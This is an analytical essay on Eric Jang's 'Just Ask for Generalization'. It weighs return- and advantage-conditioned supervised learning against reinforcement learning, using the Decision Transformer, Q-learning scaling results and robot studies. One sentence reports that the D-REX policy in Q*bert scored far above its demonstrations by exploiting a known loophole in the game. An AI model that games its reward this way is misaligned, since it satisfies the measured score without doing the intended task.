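# Eric Jang's "Just Ask for Generalization" as a guide to choosing research

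## What does the essay argue?

*Just Ask for Generalization* is a blog essay that Eric Jang published in October 2021, when he was a research scientist on Google's robotics team. The Gradient Podcast's *Eric Jang on Robots Learning at Google and Generalization via Language* (2022) describes his work there as trying to find out whether big data and small algorithms could do for robots what they had done for computer vision. The essay presents an engineering principle that Jang says guides his research taste and daily design choices. It holds that training one large model on many behaviours and asking for the one you want may be easier than optimising for that behaviour directly. Asking means giving the model a description of the wanted result as an extra input, which the field calls conditioning. Generalisation means performing well on inputs or requests that were not in the training data,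 which may well include the request for the wanted behaviour.

In *Leaving 1X* (2026), Jang traces the essay's idea to BC-Z, a robot project he worked on from 2018 to 2021, in which he bet on how much data supervised learning could absorb. He builds his case from published results (mostly other people's, with one earlier project of his own), a standard piece of mathematics, a rough cost estimate and some reports from colleagues. The essay reports no new experiments, and the rest of its argument is conjecture, which Jang mostly acknowledges.

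In supervised learning, the trainer has a target output for each input and adjusts the network until its outputs match. Jang counts the next-word prediction behind language models as supervised learning on a different task. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network acts, collects rewards, and changes so as to collect more, without being given target outputs. A network used this way is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A trajectory is the sequence of situations, actions and rewards in one attempt at a task, and the return is the total reward along it. Behaviour cloning trains a policy by supervised learning on recorded behaviour, without rewards.

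### Data before design

Jang starts from the claim that large amounts of diverse data matter more to generalisation than clever assumptions built into the model. If so, he argues, how well a model generalises is "directly proportional" to how fast you can push diverse data into a big enough network. The choice of training method then depends on throughput, which is high for supervised learning. It is stable, it can handle batches of tens of thousands of examples, and large modern networks seem able to absorb ever larger datasets.

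Jang cites two findings against the textbook worry that a network which has memorised its training data will do badly on new data. In double descent, which occurs in some problems, the error of a very large network on new data keeps falling even after its training error has reached its minimum. In "grokking", a network trained on a small synthetic problem stays at near-zero training error for a long time before it abruptly starts to generalise, and more data shortens the wait. Jang also shows pictures from DALL-E, OpenAI's text-to-image model, including a banana performing stand-up comedy. He thinks no such picture was in the training data.

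This is decent support for the view that big networks can memorise and generalise at once. It doesn't support "directly proportional", which nobody had measured. Jang's later experience somewhat supports his view on diversity. He used to believe that home robots would need millions of hours of robot data from customers' homes, but *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* (Jang, 2026) reports that broad training on rather different material, such as first-person video, transfers with only a little data from the actual robot.

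### Why reinforcement learning is a poor sponge

Suppose you want one robot to do millions of tasks. Jang writes the RL problem in the usual way:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta R(\theta), \qquad R(\theta) = E_{p(s_0)}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights, $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action drawn from the policy $p_\theta(a \mid s_t)$, and $r$ is the reward. An attempt lasts $T$ steps. The starting situation $s_0$ includes the task, and $E_{p(s_0)}$ is the average over all the starting situations the robot might face. The best weights, $\theta^*$, are those with the highest average return.

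If a perfect policy were already on hand, this would be easy: look up its action in each situation and train on that as the label. Usually there isn't one, so the learner has to work out from its own attempts which way to change. The standard tool is the log-derivative trick. Let $p_\phi(\theta)$ be a distribution from which we draw whole policies, with settings $\phi$ that we can adjust. Then

$$\nabla_\phi E_{p_\phi(\theta)}[R(\theta)] = \int R(\theta)\, \nabla_\phi p_\phi(\theta)\, d\theta = E_{p_\phi(\theta)}\big[R(\theta)\, \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(\theta)\big]$$

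where $\nabla_\phi$ is the gradient, the direction in which to move $\phi$ for the steepest increase. The last step uses the identity $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$. (Jang writes $\theta$ for both $\theta$ and $\phi$, a common shorthand and a confusing one.) What the trick buys is an average that we can estimate by sampling. Draw a policy, run it, multiply its return by the direction that would make that draw more likely, and repeat. Nobody needs a formula for how the world works. Popular algorithms such as PPO draw individual actions instead of whole policies, because the space of actions is thought to be smaller, but the logic is the same.

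There are now two averages to estimate, and both require trials. $R$ is an average over starting situations. Jang's imagined robot has millions of tasks, and even one takes many trials to measure. If the true success rate on a task is 50%, the 95% margin of error after $N$ trials is $1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / N}$, so 100 trials estimate the rate to within about 10 percentage points and 1,000 trials to within about 3. Telling a policy that succeeds 52% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time takes about 4,800 trials of each, the number needed to shrink the margin on the difference to two points.

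Averaging over actions multiplies the amount of data needed. Imagine a one-step task with 100 possible actions, only one of which is right, and a policy that picks at random. If the right action is labeled, every example pushes that action's score up by the same amount. With trial and error, about 99 attempts in 100 earn no reward and add nothing to the estimate of that push. Getting its size right to within about 10% (one standard error) takes roughly 9,900 attempts, while a single label would give the same information.

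Jang sums this up by estimating that RL needs on the order of $O(H(s_0) \cdot H(a))$ times as many attempts as supervised learning needs labels to get an equally steady gradient. $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, here over starting situations and over actions. He rightly calls the estimate "hand-wavy". Entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so 100 equally likely actions have an entropy of only about 4.6, while in the toy task above the relative noise grows with the number of actions itself. The formula is best read as a rough claim that more variety requires more trials. Jang's complaint that every update requires the full number of attempts is also too strong as stated. Errors in successive gradient steps partly cancel, so a learner does not need a precise success rate before each update. But reducing the extra variance still takes more data,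 and Jang can point to the team behind OpenAI's Dota-playing system, which needed millions of examples per update to bring the noise down to an acceptable level.

### Learning from old data, and the deadly triad

All this concerns on-policy RL, in which the model learns from attempts by its own current version. Park (2025), in *RL without TD learning*, spells out the waste: an on-policy method can use only fresh data, so it throws away whatever earlier versions collected. The obvious remedy is to learn from stored data, and the best-known way to do that is Q-learning. It trains a network $Q(s,a)$ to predict the return that will follow action $a$ in situation $s$, using as its target

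$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the next situation, $a'$ a possible next action, and $\gamma$ a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The target contains the network's own guess about the next step, or a copy's guess. Training a guess towards another guess is bootstrapping.

This approach combines the three elements of what RL researchers call the deadly triad: function approximation (a neural network in place of an exact table of values), bootstrapping, and off-policy data, meaning data that some other policy collected. Any two are usually manageable, but training can become unstable when all three are present. If $Q$ overrates an action that never appears in the stored data, the "max" selects that overestimate and copies it into the target for the previous step. The error then spreads to other situations because the network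 shares its weights across them, and no new attempts are made that could correct it.

Jang presents the triad as folk knowledge and expects it to get worse as models and task ranges grow, though the evidence he offered for this in 2021 was thin. He cites a study in which repeated bootstrapping reduced a network's effective capacity, which would hurt generalisation if large networks generalise because they have spare capacity. He also mentions that colleagues found two bootstrapping methods, AWAC and CQL, harder to get working on large robotics problems than plain behaviour cloning.

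Jang's doubts about off-policy methods such as Q-learning have held up rather well. Park (2025), in *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, observes that most of RL's real-world successes so far have come from on-policy methods. *Notes on Q-Learning Scalability*, a commentary on that post, attributes the problem to long tasks, where the bias in each bootstrapped target compounds along the chain. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested the limits with datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual and propose shortening the horizon. Jang also thought on-policy RL needed too many trials, and here the evidence goes against him. As Park notes, on-policy RL now trains language models to solve hard problems in mathematics and code.

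### Learn all the behaviours, then ask

Because Jang thinks supervised learning absorbs data well and RL absorbs it badly, he suggests using supervised learning to get RL's results. He proposes training one model to imitate many policies, good and bad, rather than searching for the best one. Each policy is labelled with how it turned out, and the model is then conditioned on a good outcome. His leading example is the Decision Transformer, which takes the desired return as an input. He also cites AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, which did better when it imitated all human players, with skill level as an input, than when it imitated only experts.

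The label need not be a score. It could be a goal, or a sentence that someone writes after watching the trajectory, as if it had been the instruction all along (hindsight labelling). Jang likes sentences best, because one can describe a trajectory by its task, its skill or even how "animal-like" it looks, and combine the descriptions freely. He boils the method down to three steps:

1. Choose a training method that can drive the training error down on massive datasets, which in practice means supervised learning.
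2. To get good at one task, train on many related but different tasks, with the task as an input. At test time, condition on the task you want.
3. Choose descriptions that divide up the data well and still make sense for cases held out of training. Natural language is a good choice.

Jang acknowledges that treating optimisation as a kind of inference was not new. He adds the "meta-problem", which involves collecting many problems whose solutions are easy to get, training a network to map problems to solutions, and then giving it the problem whose solution is hard to get. This depends on the network generalising to that last problem, which is deliberately left out of the training data. Jang conjectures in the title that it will, but he gives no way to tell in advance how far.

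Two of his examples need a closer look, because they are supposed to show the recipe going beyond its data. D-REX, by Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, starts from mediocre demonstrations with no rewards attached. It clones them, then makes the clone worse on purpose by replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. More noise should mean worse performance, so the noise level ranks the trajectories for free. A network $\hat{R}$ then learns to score trajectories so that the less noisy one of each pair tends to win, with probability

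$$P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat{R}(\tau_i)} + e^{\hat{R}(\tau_j)}}$$

The hope is that the scores remain sensible for trajectories better than any in the data. Jang says the model "magically extrapolates" to them. In tests with two simulated robots and seven Atari games, the resulting policies beat the best demonstration on every task except Pong.

Jang's four-step summary leaves out the last stage, in which Brown and colleagues use the learned reward to train the final policy with PPO, for 50 million frames on each Atari game. Generalisation therefore replaces the hand-written reward, but ordinary RL still does the optimising. Their numbers are also the best of three training runs, and in Q\*bert the policy scored over 22,000 against a best demonstration of 850 by exploiting a known loophole in the game. Two papers also challenge the assumption that performance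 falls as noise increases. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) learned the relation between noise and performance from data instead of assuming a ranking, and its method beat D-REX by 87.5% on average over three robotics tasks. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains.

*Watch, Try, Learn* (Zhou, Jang and colleagues, 2019) is a better fit. It trained one policy to watch a single demonstration of a task and attempt it. A second policy received the demonstration, the attempt and whether it succeeded, and learned by imitation to reproduce a different successful demonstration of the same task. This turned improving after a failure into a prediction problem. In a simulated gripper environment with objects not seen in training, the system succeeded 42% of the time after one demonstration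 and one attempt, compared with 30% for imitation from the demonstration alone. A cloned policy fine-tuned with RL on each task separately needed about 2,500 attempts per task to reach 39%. The system therefore needed far fewer attempts at test time, but it improved only once, and the new tasks came from the same four families as the training tasks (pressing buttons, grasping, pushing, pick and place). Zhou and colleagues left new kinds of task to future work.

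Jang puts these examples into a table:

| Goal | Direct optimisation | "Generalize and infer" |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a rare reward | Brute-force exploration for a policy that gets it | Decision Transformer: learn actions given the return, from many policies, then condition on success. Hindsight Experience Replay: work out which task each trajectory solved, learn trajectories given tasks, then condition on the wanted task |
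| Learn a reward function from imperfect trajectories | Offline inverse RL (inferring the reward from recorded behaviour) | D-REX: degrade the trajectories, then extrapolate to better ones |
| Improve a policy from experience | Q-learning or policy gradients | Watch-Try-Learn: predict the improved policy from the old one, its experience and the task |
| Adapt a simulated policy to the real world | RL fine-tuning that needs few trials | Domain randomisation: train across many varied simulators, so that reality looks like one more |

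The methods in the right-hand column rely on RL more than the layout implies. Hindsight Experience Replay began as an add-on to off-policy RL, and people commonly use RL to train policies in domain-randomised simulators. Only the Decision Transformer and Watch-Try-Learn learn their policies entirely by supervised learning. Read generously, the table shows that generalisation can solve part of each problem, which is useful to know but a weaker claim than that it can replace RL.

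### Consciousness and language

Jang then takes the principle to an extreme with a "recipe for consciousness". One would first train a model to imitate many agents, each described in words, then let it interact with a stranger for a while and tell it to behave as if it were that stranger. Next, one would put the model, a copy of it and dozens of other agents into one episode where they imitate and watch one another, and ask the copy to behave as the original would when pretending to be the copy. To do this well, the copy needs some representation of how it looks from outside. Jang prefers this to the idea that any system which models itself for planning is conscious, because a simple maze-solving program would then count as conscious. His stated aim is a convincing imitation of consciousness, and the essay reports no attempt to build or test the recipe. In shorter answers in an appendix,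 he applies the recipe to alignment and accepts that a little search alongside learning can help.

Two months later Jang returned to a question the essay had skipped, how much is too much to ask for. In *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization*, Jang (2021) proposes that the structure of language is the structure of generalisation. He borrows a five-part scheme from research on language models. One part is systematicity: someone who has met "Bob ate pizza" and "Alice ran home" can understand "Bob ran home". Another is productivity, the handling of sequences longer than any in training. The same categories apply to a robot that stacks blocks, which must handle new arrangements and taller towers even though no words are involved. Jang therefore argues that a model that has learned language may already hold the structure that other fields need, and that one could "bolt" it onto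 them. He forecast, with 0.7 confidence, that within five years a leading model on a purely visual benchmark would draw on internet-scale language data.

Jang offers two pieces of evidence for his claim that language and generalisation have the same structure. Lu and colleagues froze the inner layers of a language model, retrained only its input and output ends, and got it to work on images, protein folding and numerical tasks. In BC-Z, a robot put a bottle in a tray on command, although it had never trained on that task or seen the two objects together. Its only instruction was a standard language model's encoding of the sentence. Both results suggest that language training carries over to other domains, but neither comes near showing that the two structures are the same. The five categories are also loose enough to fit almost any skill with parts, and Jang himself cannot decide whether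 "wash many dishes" tests systematicity or productivity. The most persuasive detail is that his team struggled for years to instruct the robot with videos of people doing the task, and saw generalisation to unseen tasks only after they forced the encodings of the videos to match those of the sentences.

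## When does asking for a high score work, and when does it fail?

The Decision Transformer is the cleanest test of Jang's principle because it is trained only by supervised learning. In *Decision Transformer* (2021), Chen, Lu and colleagues took a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and fed it returns, situations and actions instead of words. Two methods from 2019, Upside-Down RL and Reward-Conditioned Policies, had already given a policy the wanted return as an input, as Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues note in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022). Those methods learned while the agent was still gathering data, whereas the Decision Transformer learns from a fixed set of old trajectories, a setting known as offline RL.

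### How the Decision Transformer works

The first step is hindsight labelling. For every step $t$ of a recorded trajectory, add up the rewards from there to the end:

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

This is the return-to-go. An attempt with rewards 0, 2 and 3 has returns-to-go of 5, 5 and 3. The trajectory then becomes one long sequence, $(\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \dots)$.

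In training, the network sees the last $K$ steps of such a sequence, up to the current situation, and predicts the action that came next in the data. Where the actions are discrete, such as joystick moves, the loss is the usual one for next-word prediction:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta\big(a_t \mid \hat{R}_{t-K+1}, s_{t-K+1}, a_{t-K+1}, \dots, \hat{R}_t, s_t\big)$$

For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the loss is squared error instead. Training uses no bootstrapping, so the deadly triad never arises.

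To use the model, you pick a target return and enter it as the first return-to-go. The model produces an action, the environment gives a reward, and you subtract that reward from the target before the next step. For example, if the target is 5 and the first reward is 2, the next target is 3.

Chen and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer mainly with CQL, the cautious form of Q-learning that Jang's colleagues had found hard to get working. On simulated walking and running robots, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 points and CQL averaged 63.9, on a scale where an expert scores 100. On four Atari games, using 1% of a standard dataset, it was competitive with CQL on three but scored far lower on Q\*bert (15 to 104). It did best on a puzzle in which the agent must pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third, and gets no reward until it opens the door. Trained on 1,000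 random attempts, it succeeded 71.8% of the time, compared with 13.1% for CQL.

But cloning only the successful attempts, a much simpler method, did nearly as well on the puzzle, at 69.9%. On the robot datasets where Chen and colleagues tried it, cloning the best tenth of the data averaged 56.7, against 56.1 for the Decision Transformer. So some of the apparent benefit of asking for a high score comes from selecting good data. Atari is the exception and supports Jang's argument. With so little data, cloning the best tenth scored 28.5 in Breakout, against 267.5 for the Decision Transformer, which suggests that models can learn from mediocre attempts too.

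### What it learns, and the trouble with luck

Suppose there is unlimited data and the network fits it perfectly. Bayes' rule then gives the resulting policy exactly:

$$p(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\beta(a \mid s)\, p(R \mid s, a)}{p(R \mid s)} \;\propto\; \beta(a \mid s)\, p(R \mid s, a)$$

Here $\beta$ is the behaviour in the data, meaning how often action $a$ was taken in situation $s$, and $R$ is the return still to come. The policy starts from this behaviour and reweights each action by how often the requested return followed it. The formula doesn't search for the best action, and an action that was often followed by $R$ can still be a poor one.

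Take a choice between two buttons. "Safe" always pays 5. "Gamble" pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 1 on average. The data contain both equally often. Now ask for 10:

$$p(\text{gamble} \mid R = 10) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0} = 1$$

The model gambles every time and earns 1 on average, when it could have earned 5. More data won't help, because the formula already assumes infinite data. Asking for 5 would fix this, but you would have to know that 5 is the right score to ask for.

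Sometimes no requested score makes the model reliably choose the best action. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with numbers added here, a good action wins 90% of the time and a bad one 10%, but the data contain the bad action nine times as often. Both actions then account for the same number of wins (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1), so a model asked for a win chooses each half the time. It wins 50% of the time, when always choosing the good action would win 90%. Asking for a loss, the only other possible return, wouldn't help.

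*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that a request is reliably achievable if and only if knowing that a trajectory met it gives you no further information about how the world responded to the actions. "Got 10" fails because it reveals that the gamble succeeded. Jang prefers labels that are sentences about what happened, but these fail in the same way if the sentence is "won the game".

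Their remedy, ESPER, groups trajectories in a way that doesn't depend on luck, then labels each trajectory with its group's average return. They tested it on a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random and the agent earns 1 for building a 128 tile. The Decision Transformer scored 0.57, CQL 0.70 and ESPER 0.81. The Decision Transformer did no better with all 5 million frames of data than with 5% of them. In Connect Four against an opponent with a random weakness, the Decision Transformer beats CQL by 0.80 to 0.61 in their results table, but they write that it could not average more than 0.2. So chance doesn't ruin every task, but it limits performance on some in a way that scale cannot fix.

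### Joining two halves of a success

The other failure can happen without randomness. Suppose an agent starts at A and can move to M or to a dead end. In some of the recorded attempts, the agent went from A to M and then made a mistake, and in others it went from A to the dead end. All of these attempts had a return of 0. In other attempts, the agent started at M and went straight to success, for a return of 1. The best route from A is clearly to go to M and then to success.

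The conditional formula can't choose a move from A when asked for a score of 1. No attempt from A ever earned 1, so $p(R=1 \mid \text{A}, a)$ is zero for both moves and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Asking for 0 reproduces the old mix of moves. Q-learning avoids this problem by learning that M is worth 1, because success is one good action away, and then passing that value back to the move from A to M. RL researchers call this stitching, and it's what bootstrapping is for.

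The example follows one by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, who also proved when return conditioning does work. Their theorem has three conditions:

1. From every starting situation, the attempts in the data reach the requested return with at least some probability $\alpha$.
2. The world is nearly deterministic: the same action in the same situation has the same result, except with a probability of at most $\epsilon$.
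3. The request is consistent, which is to say that it goes down by each reward received.

The average return then falls short of the request by at most $\epsilon(1/\alpha + 2)H^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1. In a deterministic world $\epsilon$ is zero, so asking for the best possible return gets it. Even a little randomness weakens the guarantee substantially. With ten steps, a surprise once in 1,000 actions and a return that 1% of attempts reach, the bound allows a shortfall of 10.2, more than the highest possible return of 10.

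The first condition is the difficult one for Jang's proposal because it requires that somebody has already achieved what you are asking for. Meeting it can also take a huge amount of data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic task with only four situations in which any request that leads to the better opening move needs something like $10^{H/2}$ trajectories, where $H$ is the number of steps. For a task of 20 steps, that is ten billion trajectories.

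Jang could reply that the formula describes a perfect fit to the data, while his bet was always on what a network does beyond its data. A little evidence supports him. In the Atari game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues asked for more than the best return in the dataset and sometimes got it. But when Brandfonbrener and colleagues built small navigation tasks that required stitching, the Decision Transformer failed all of them. A simpler return-conditioned network, which looked only at the current position, solved the easy version, apparently because the most common behaviour happened to lead the right way. It also failed once they added trajectories that led elsewhere. These were small networks on toy problems, so the results don't rule out stitching by a large model trained on many tasks, but they do put the burden of proof on anyone who expects it.

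### The Atari contest of 2022

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022), which Jang co-wrote, was the first big test on many tasks at once. The team trained one network of 200 million parameters on 41 Atari games. The data were 4.1 billion steps recorded while other agents were learning the games, and ranged from beginner to expert play.

They also changed how the asking works. Nobody had to choose a target for each game. The model predicts which returns are plausible from the current position, and the sampling procedure then tilts that prediction towards high ones, by drawing $R$ with log-probability

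$$\log p_\theta(R \mid \dots) + \kappa\, \frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}$$

up to a constant, with $\kappa = 10$. In effect the request is "as high as is believable", renewed at every step.

The model scored 126% of human level on a measure that averages the middle half of the games, while its training data averaged 101%. It beat plain cloning in 31 of the 41 games, and training on all the data worked better than training on the best tenth. CQL did not improve as its network grew. This was about the strongest support Jang's thesis could get, though it came from a single training run, and networks trained on one game each still did better.

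The reply came six months later. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022), by Aviral Kumar and colleagues, kept CQL and changed what surrounded it. They used a different image network (a ResNet), had the model predict a distribution over returns instead of a single number, and held the size of its internal features fixed. They then trained on 40 of the games, again with one run per setting:

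| Training data | Level of the data | Decision Transformer | Scaled Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the earlier agents did (2 billion steps) | 93.5% | 111.8% | 114.1% |
| Only the first fifth of it (400 million steps) | 51% | 30.6% | 77.8% |

With good data there is little between them, and Q-learning got there with 80 million parameters to the Decision Transformer's 200 million. With poor data, asking for a high score gave play well below the average of the data, while Q-learning rose well above it. That is what the stitching argument predicts. (The Decision Transformer's 111.8% here and 126% in the earlier paper come from datasets of different sizes, so only the comparisons within each paper are safe.)

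Kumar and colleagues also blamed CQL's earlier failure to scale on the image network that Lee and colleagues had paired it with, and pointed out that return conditioning had scaled badly with that network too. This somewhat weakens Jang's expectation that bootstrapping would get worse as models grew. Both papers are now dated, and 200 million parameters is tiny by 2026 standards, but the dependence on data quality has lasted.

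### When the request has no effect

Often the model barely responds to the requested score, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) asked several return-conditioned models for returns across the whole range of standard robot benchmarks, with 30 attempts per target, and measured the typical gap between the requested and obtained scores. The Decision Transformer was off by 21 points on average over nine datasets.

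The worst case was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, where the gap was about 30 points on two of the three datasets. If the targets ran evenly from 0 to 100, a policy that ignored them and always scored 43 would also be off by about 30. The Decision Transformer usually scores around 40 on those datasets. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues, who reported in 2021 that requested and obtained returns matched almost perfectly on HalfCheetah. Their plot only covers targets up to about 50, which may explain part of the difference but can't explain all of it.

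Yang and Zhang fix this with a Q-function. During training they slightly raise or lower the requested return, and add a penalty whenever a higher request produces an action that the Q-function rates as worse. This cuts the average gap to 9 points and raises the top scores. It also makes requests more useful for getting new behaviour. After training the model on ordinary running data, they had it run at particular speeds, controlling it only through the requested return. It scored −142, compared with −765 for the Decision Transformer and −122 for a method trained on the speed task itself. This is the kind of generalization Jang had in mind, but it required a Q-function, which he had hoped to do without.

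### Asking a robot for a better action

The most impressive use of the idea so far is on real robots. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. They first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For each task, they then let the robot practise, with a person sometimes taking over to correct it, and trained the model again on everything collected.

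What they condition on is the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the usual behaviour in that situation. To get it they train a second network, the value function $V$, to predict the return still to come. Every step costs 1 and failure costs a lot, so $V$ amounts to a forecast of how long success will take. The advantage of the action at step $t$ is then

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t)$$

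or what the next $N$ steps earned, plus the outlook afterwards, minus the outlook before. If $A_t$ clears a threshold for the task, the training example gets the words "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always count as positive. The policy learns from all of it by supervised learning, and in use the input always says "positive".

This change helps in both toy problems. In the stitching example, suppose that half the attempts passing through M succeeded, so $V(\text{M}) = 0.5$, while $V(\text{A}) = 0$. The move from A to M now has an advantage of 0.5, even though every attempt that made it went on to fail, and the move to the dead end has an advantage of 0. Asking for "positive" with a threshold of zero therefore picks M. With the two buttons, the average payout in the data is 3. Safe always pays 2 more than that, while gamble pays more than the average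 only when it wins, one time in ten. Asking for "positive" therefore chooses safe ten times in eleven and earns about 4.6 on average. Luck still affects the results through the rewards actually received, but it does far less damage than before.

On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, the full method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failures. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Some of the improvement must come from the extra practice and the corrections. But Amin and colleagues also trained a version of PPO, the RL algorithm from Jang's essay, on the same robot data, and they report that conditioning did significantly better.

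This mostly amends Jang's argument, though his training recipe remains largely intact: keeping the bad data, labelling it, using a supervised loss, and asking for the good part. The value function also fits his preferences, because it learns by predicting recorded returns, with no bootstrapped targets. But the label is now a second network's estimate of how good each action is, a standard component of RL, and can't be read directly off the trajectory. Asking for good actions is only meaningful if that estimate is good. The request is also modest, since "Advantage: positive" is common in the training data. The robot improves by repeating its better moves, practising and relabelling, and is never asked for a score that hasn't been reached before.

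Switching to advantages doesn't guarantee that the model will respond to the request either. Zhou and Levine, who also co-wrote the $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ paper, tested this in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026). They trained simple policies conditioned on a numerical advantage for 20 simulated tasks and found that replacing the true advantages with random ones hardly changed the training gradient. Moving the requested advantage from the 10th to the 90th percentile changed the actions less than half as much as ordinary sampling noise did. They argue that this happens because the policy can lower its training loss by predicting actions from the situation alone. This is a problem for the first step of Jang's recipe, because a model can reach a very low training error without learning to do what you ask.

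Zhou and Levine object to the form of the request too. A policy conditioned on a given advantage aims at that level, and so avoids actions that are better as well as those that are worse. They would rather have

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \beta(a \mid s)\, e^{A(s,a)/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how far the policy may stray from the data. This is the conditional formula with $p(R \mid s,a)$ replaced by a term that always grows with the advantage. To approximate it, they run the policy with a high request and with a low one, and push the action in the direction in which the two differ. Together with changes to training that make the policy respond to the request, this beat earlier RL methods on 26 long tasks with sparse rewards.

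## Is "scale first, then ask" a good rule for choosing research?

Researchers always have more ideas than time to try them, so they have to guess which problems and methods will prove worthwhile. Research taste is the judgement that guides those guesses. *Two rules for good research taste*, by the alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, describes it as a set of heuristics for deciding which problems to tackle and which papers to read. Jang's heuristic, shortened to "scale first, then ask", is to train a big network on as much varied data as possible by the simplest method that works, and to ask for the behaviour you want before building anything special to produce it. The heuristic can sometimes be wrong and still be a good rule, as long as it works better than the other rules a researcher might have followed.

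### How it differs from the bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws a similar rule from 70 years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built in what they knew about the domain. This helped for a while, then stopped helping, and general methods that could use more computation overtook it. Sutton argues that human knowledge looks like the only way to improve during a single project, because the available computation is roughly fixed. Over a decade, though, computation gets much cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years, and a method that can't use the extra computation falls behind.

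Sutton names search and learning as two ways of using computation without an obvious ceiling. Jang's rule is narrower, because it favours learning over search and supervised learning over trial and error. When the researcher Alexander Terenin asked whether learning could replace search completely, Jang agreed that light search can help a lot. But he would use more learning where search gets too hard, which he thought was true of most RL tasks. He added in *Just Ask for Generalization* that supervised learning is still a kind of search through the network's possible weights, with far more gradient signal per unit of computation. So if he disagrees with Sutton, it is about which use of computation currently helps most, and that can change as models improve.

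Jang also tried to explain why nobody had already pushed such a simple idea to its limit. He guessed that the field rewards intellectual complexity, and that few people who praise simple ideas are willing to scale them up. He also thought that researchers don't take generalisation for granted, so they find it quicker to build in an assumption. This second reason is Sutton's point about short-term gains. The first is hard to test, and anyone whose own idea is simple has a motive to believe it.

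Garriga-Alonso offers an anecdote in its favour. As a student he was drawn to Bayesian machine learning partly because the mathematics was so hard. He spent years mastering it before he understood why it wouldn't work. He now distrusts any direction with a lot of mathematics and "promise" but no impressive results, and any effect that appears only when some quantity becomes infinite. He advises building on technology that clearly works, such as deep learning, unless you have strong results or a good intuition for a new approach. He doesn't refer to Jang, and the two rules can conflict, because Jang was betting on generalisation that large models had only begun to show.

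### The robot bet

*BC-Z* (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022), the robot project behind the essay, put that bet into practice. Seven operators used virtual-reality controllers to steer 12 robot arms through 100 tasks, such as putting grapes in a bowl or wiping a tray, and collected 25,877 episodes, or 125 hours of robot time. A network then learned by imitation to predict the arm's next movement from a camera image and an encoding of the instruction.

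They tested it on tasks for which it had seen no demonstrations, most of them with combinations of objects that had never appeared together in training. The usually quoted figure, 44% success on 24 unseen tasks, leaves out the tasks where the robot never succeeded. Over all 28 tasks in the results table, it succeeded 38% of the time with one distracting object present and 32% with four or five, compared with 40% on tasks it had trained on. So most of the failures had little to do with the tasks being new. The robot usually understood the request and moved towards the right objects, but lacked the skill to complete the last centimetre of the movement.

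The best evidence for scale is a comparison on one task, putting a bottle in a ceramic bowl, which shows how much training on other tasks can help. A network trained only on that task's 1,000 demonstrations succeeded 5% of the time, while one trained on all 100 tasks succeeded 52% of the time.

Two other comparisons are less favorable to the rule. In over half of the episodes, the current policy tried a task while a person stood by to take over. With the same total number of episodes, replacing half of the ordinary demonstrations with these corrected attempts raised success from 27% to 53% on the bottle task, and from 23% to 47% over eight tasks. Finn and Jang (2022), in *Can Robots Follow Instructions for New Tasks?*, attribute this to compounding errors. A small mistake puts the robot in a situation the perfect demonstrations never covered, and the correction shows it how to recover. The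 training is still supervised, but the data come from the model's own latest attempts, as in on-policy RL.

The second comparison concerns what the network was trained to predict. When a human's movements are recorded ten times a second, each one is tiny, and a network that copies them dithers. The team therefore trained the network to predict where the arm would be several steps later, using a hand-written procedure to choose the number of steps. The network succeeded on the bottle task 45% of the time with this change and 3% without it. One poor design choice made the data nearly useless here, though data may still matter more than clever design in general.

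Scale also made testing harder. A month before the essay, Jang (2021) wrote that a three-year robotics project, evidently this one, had completely reversed his views on evaluation. The team had avoided simulation and worked mostly on real robots. He became convinced that anyone studying general-purpose robots needs ways to evaluate a policy without running it on a robot, because a policy that can do more things takes more trials to evaluate.

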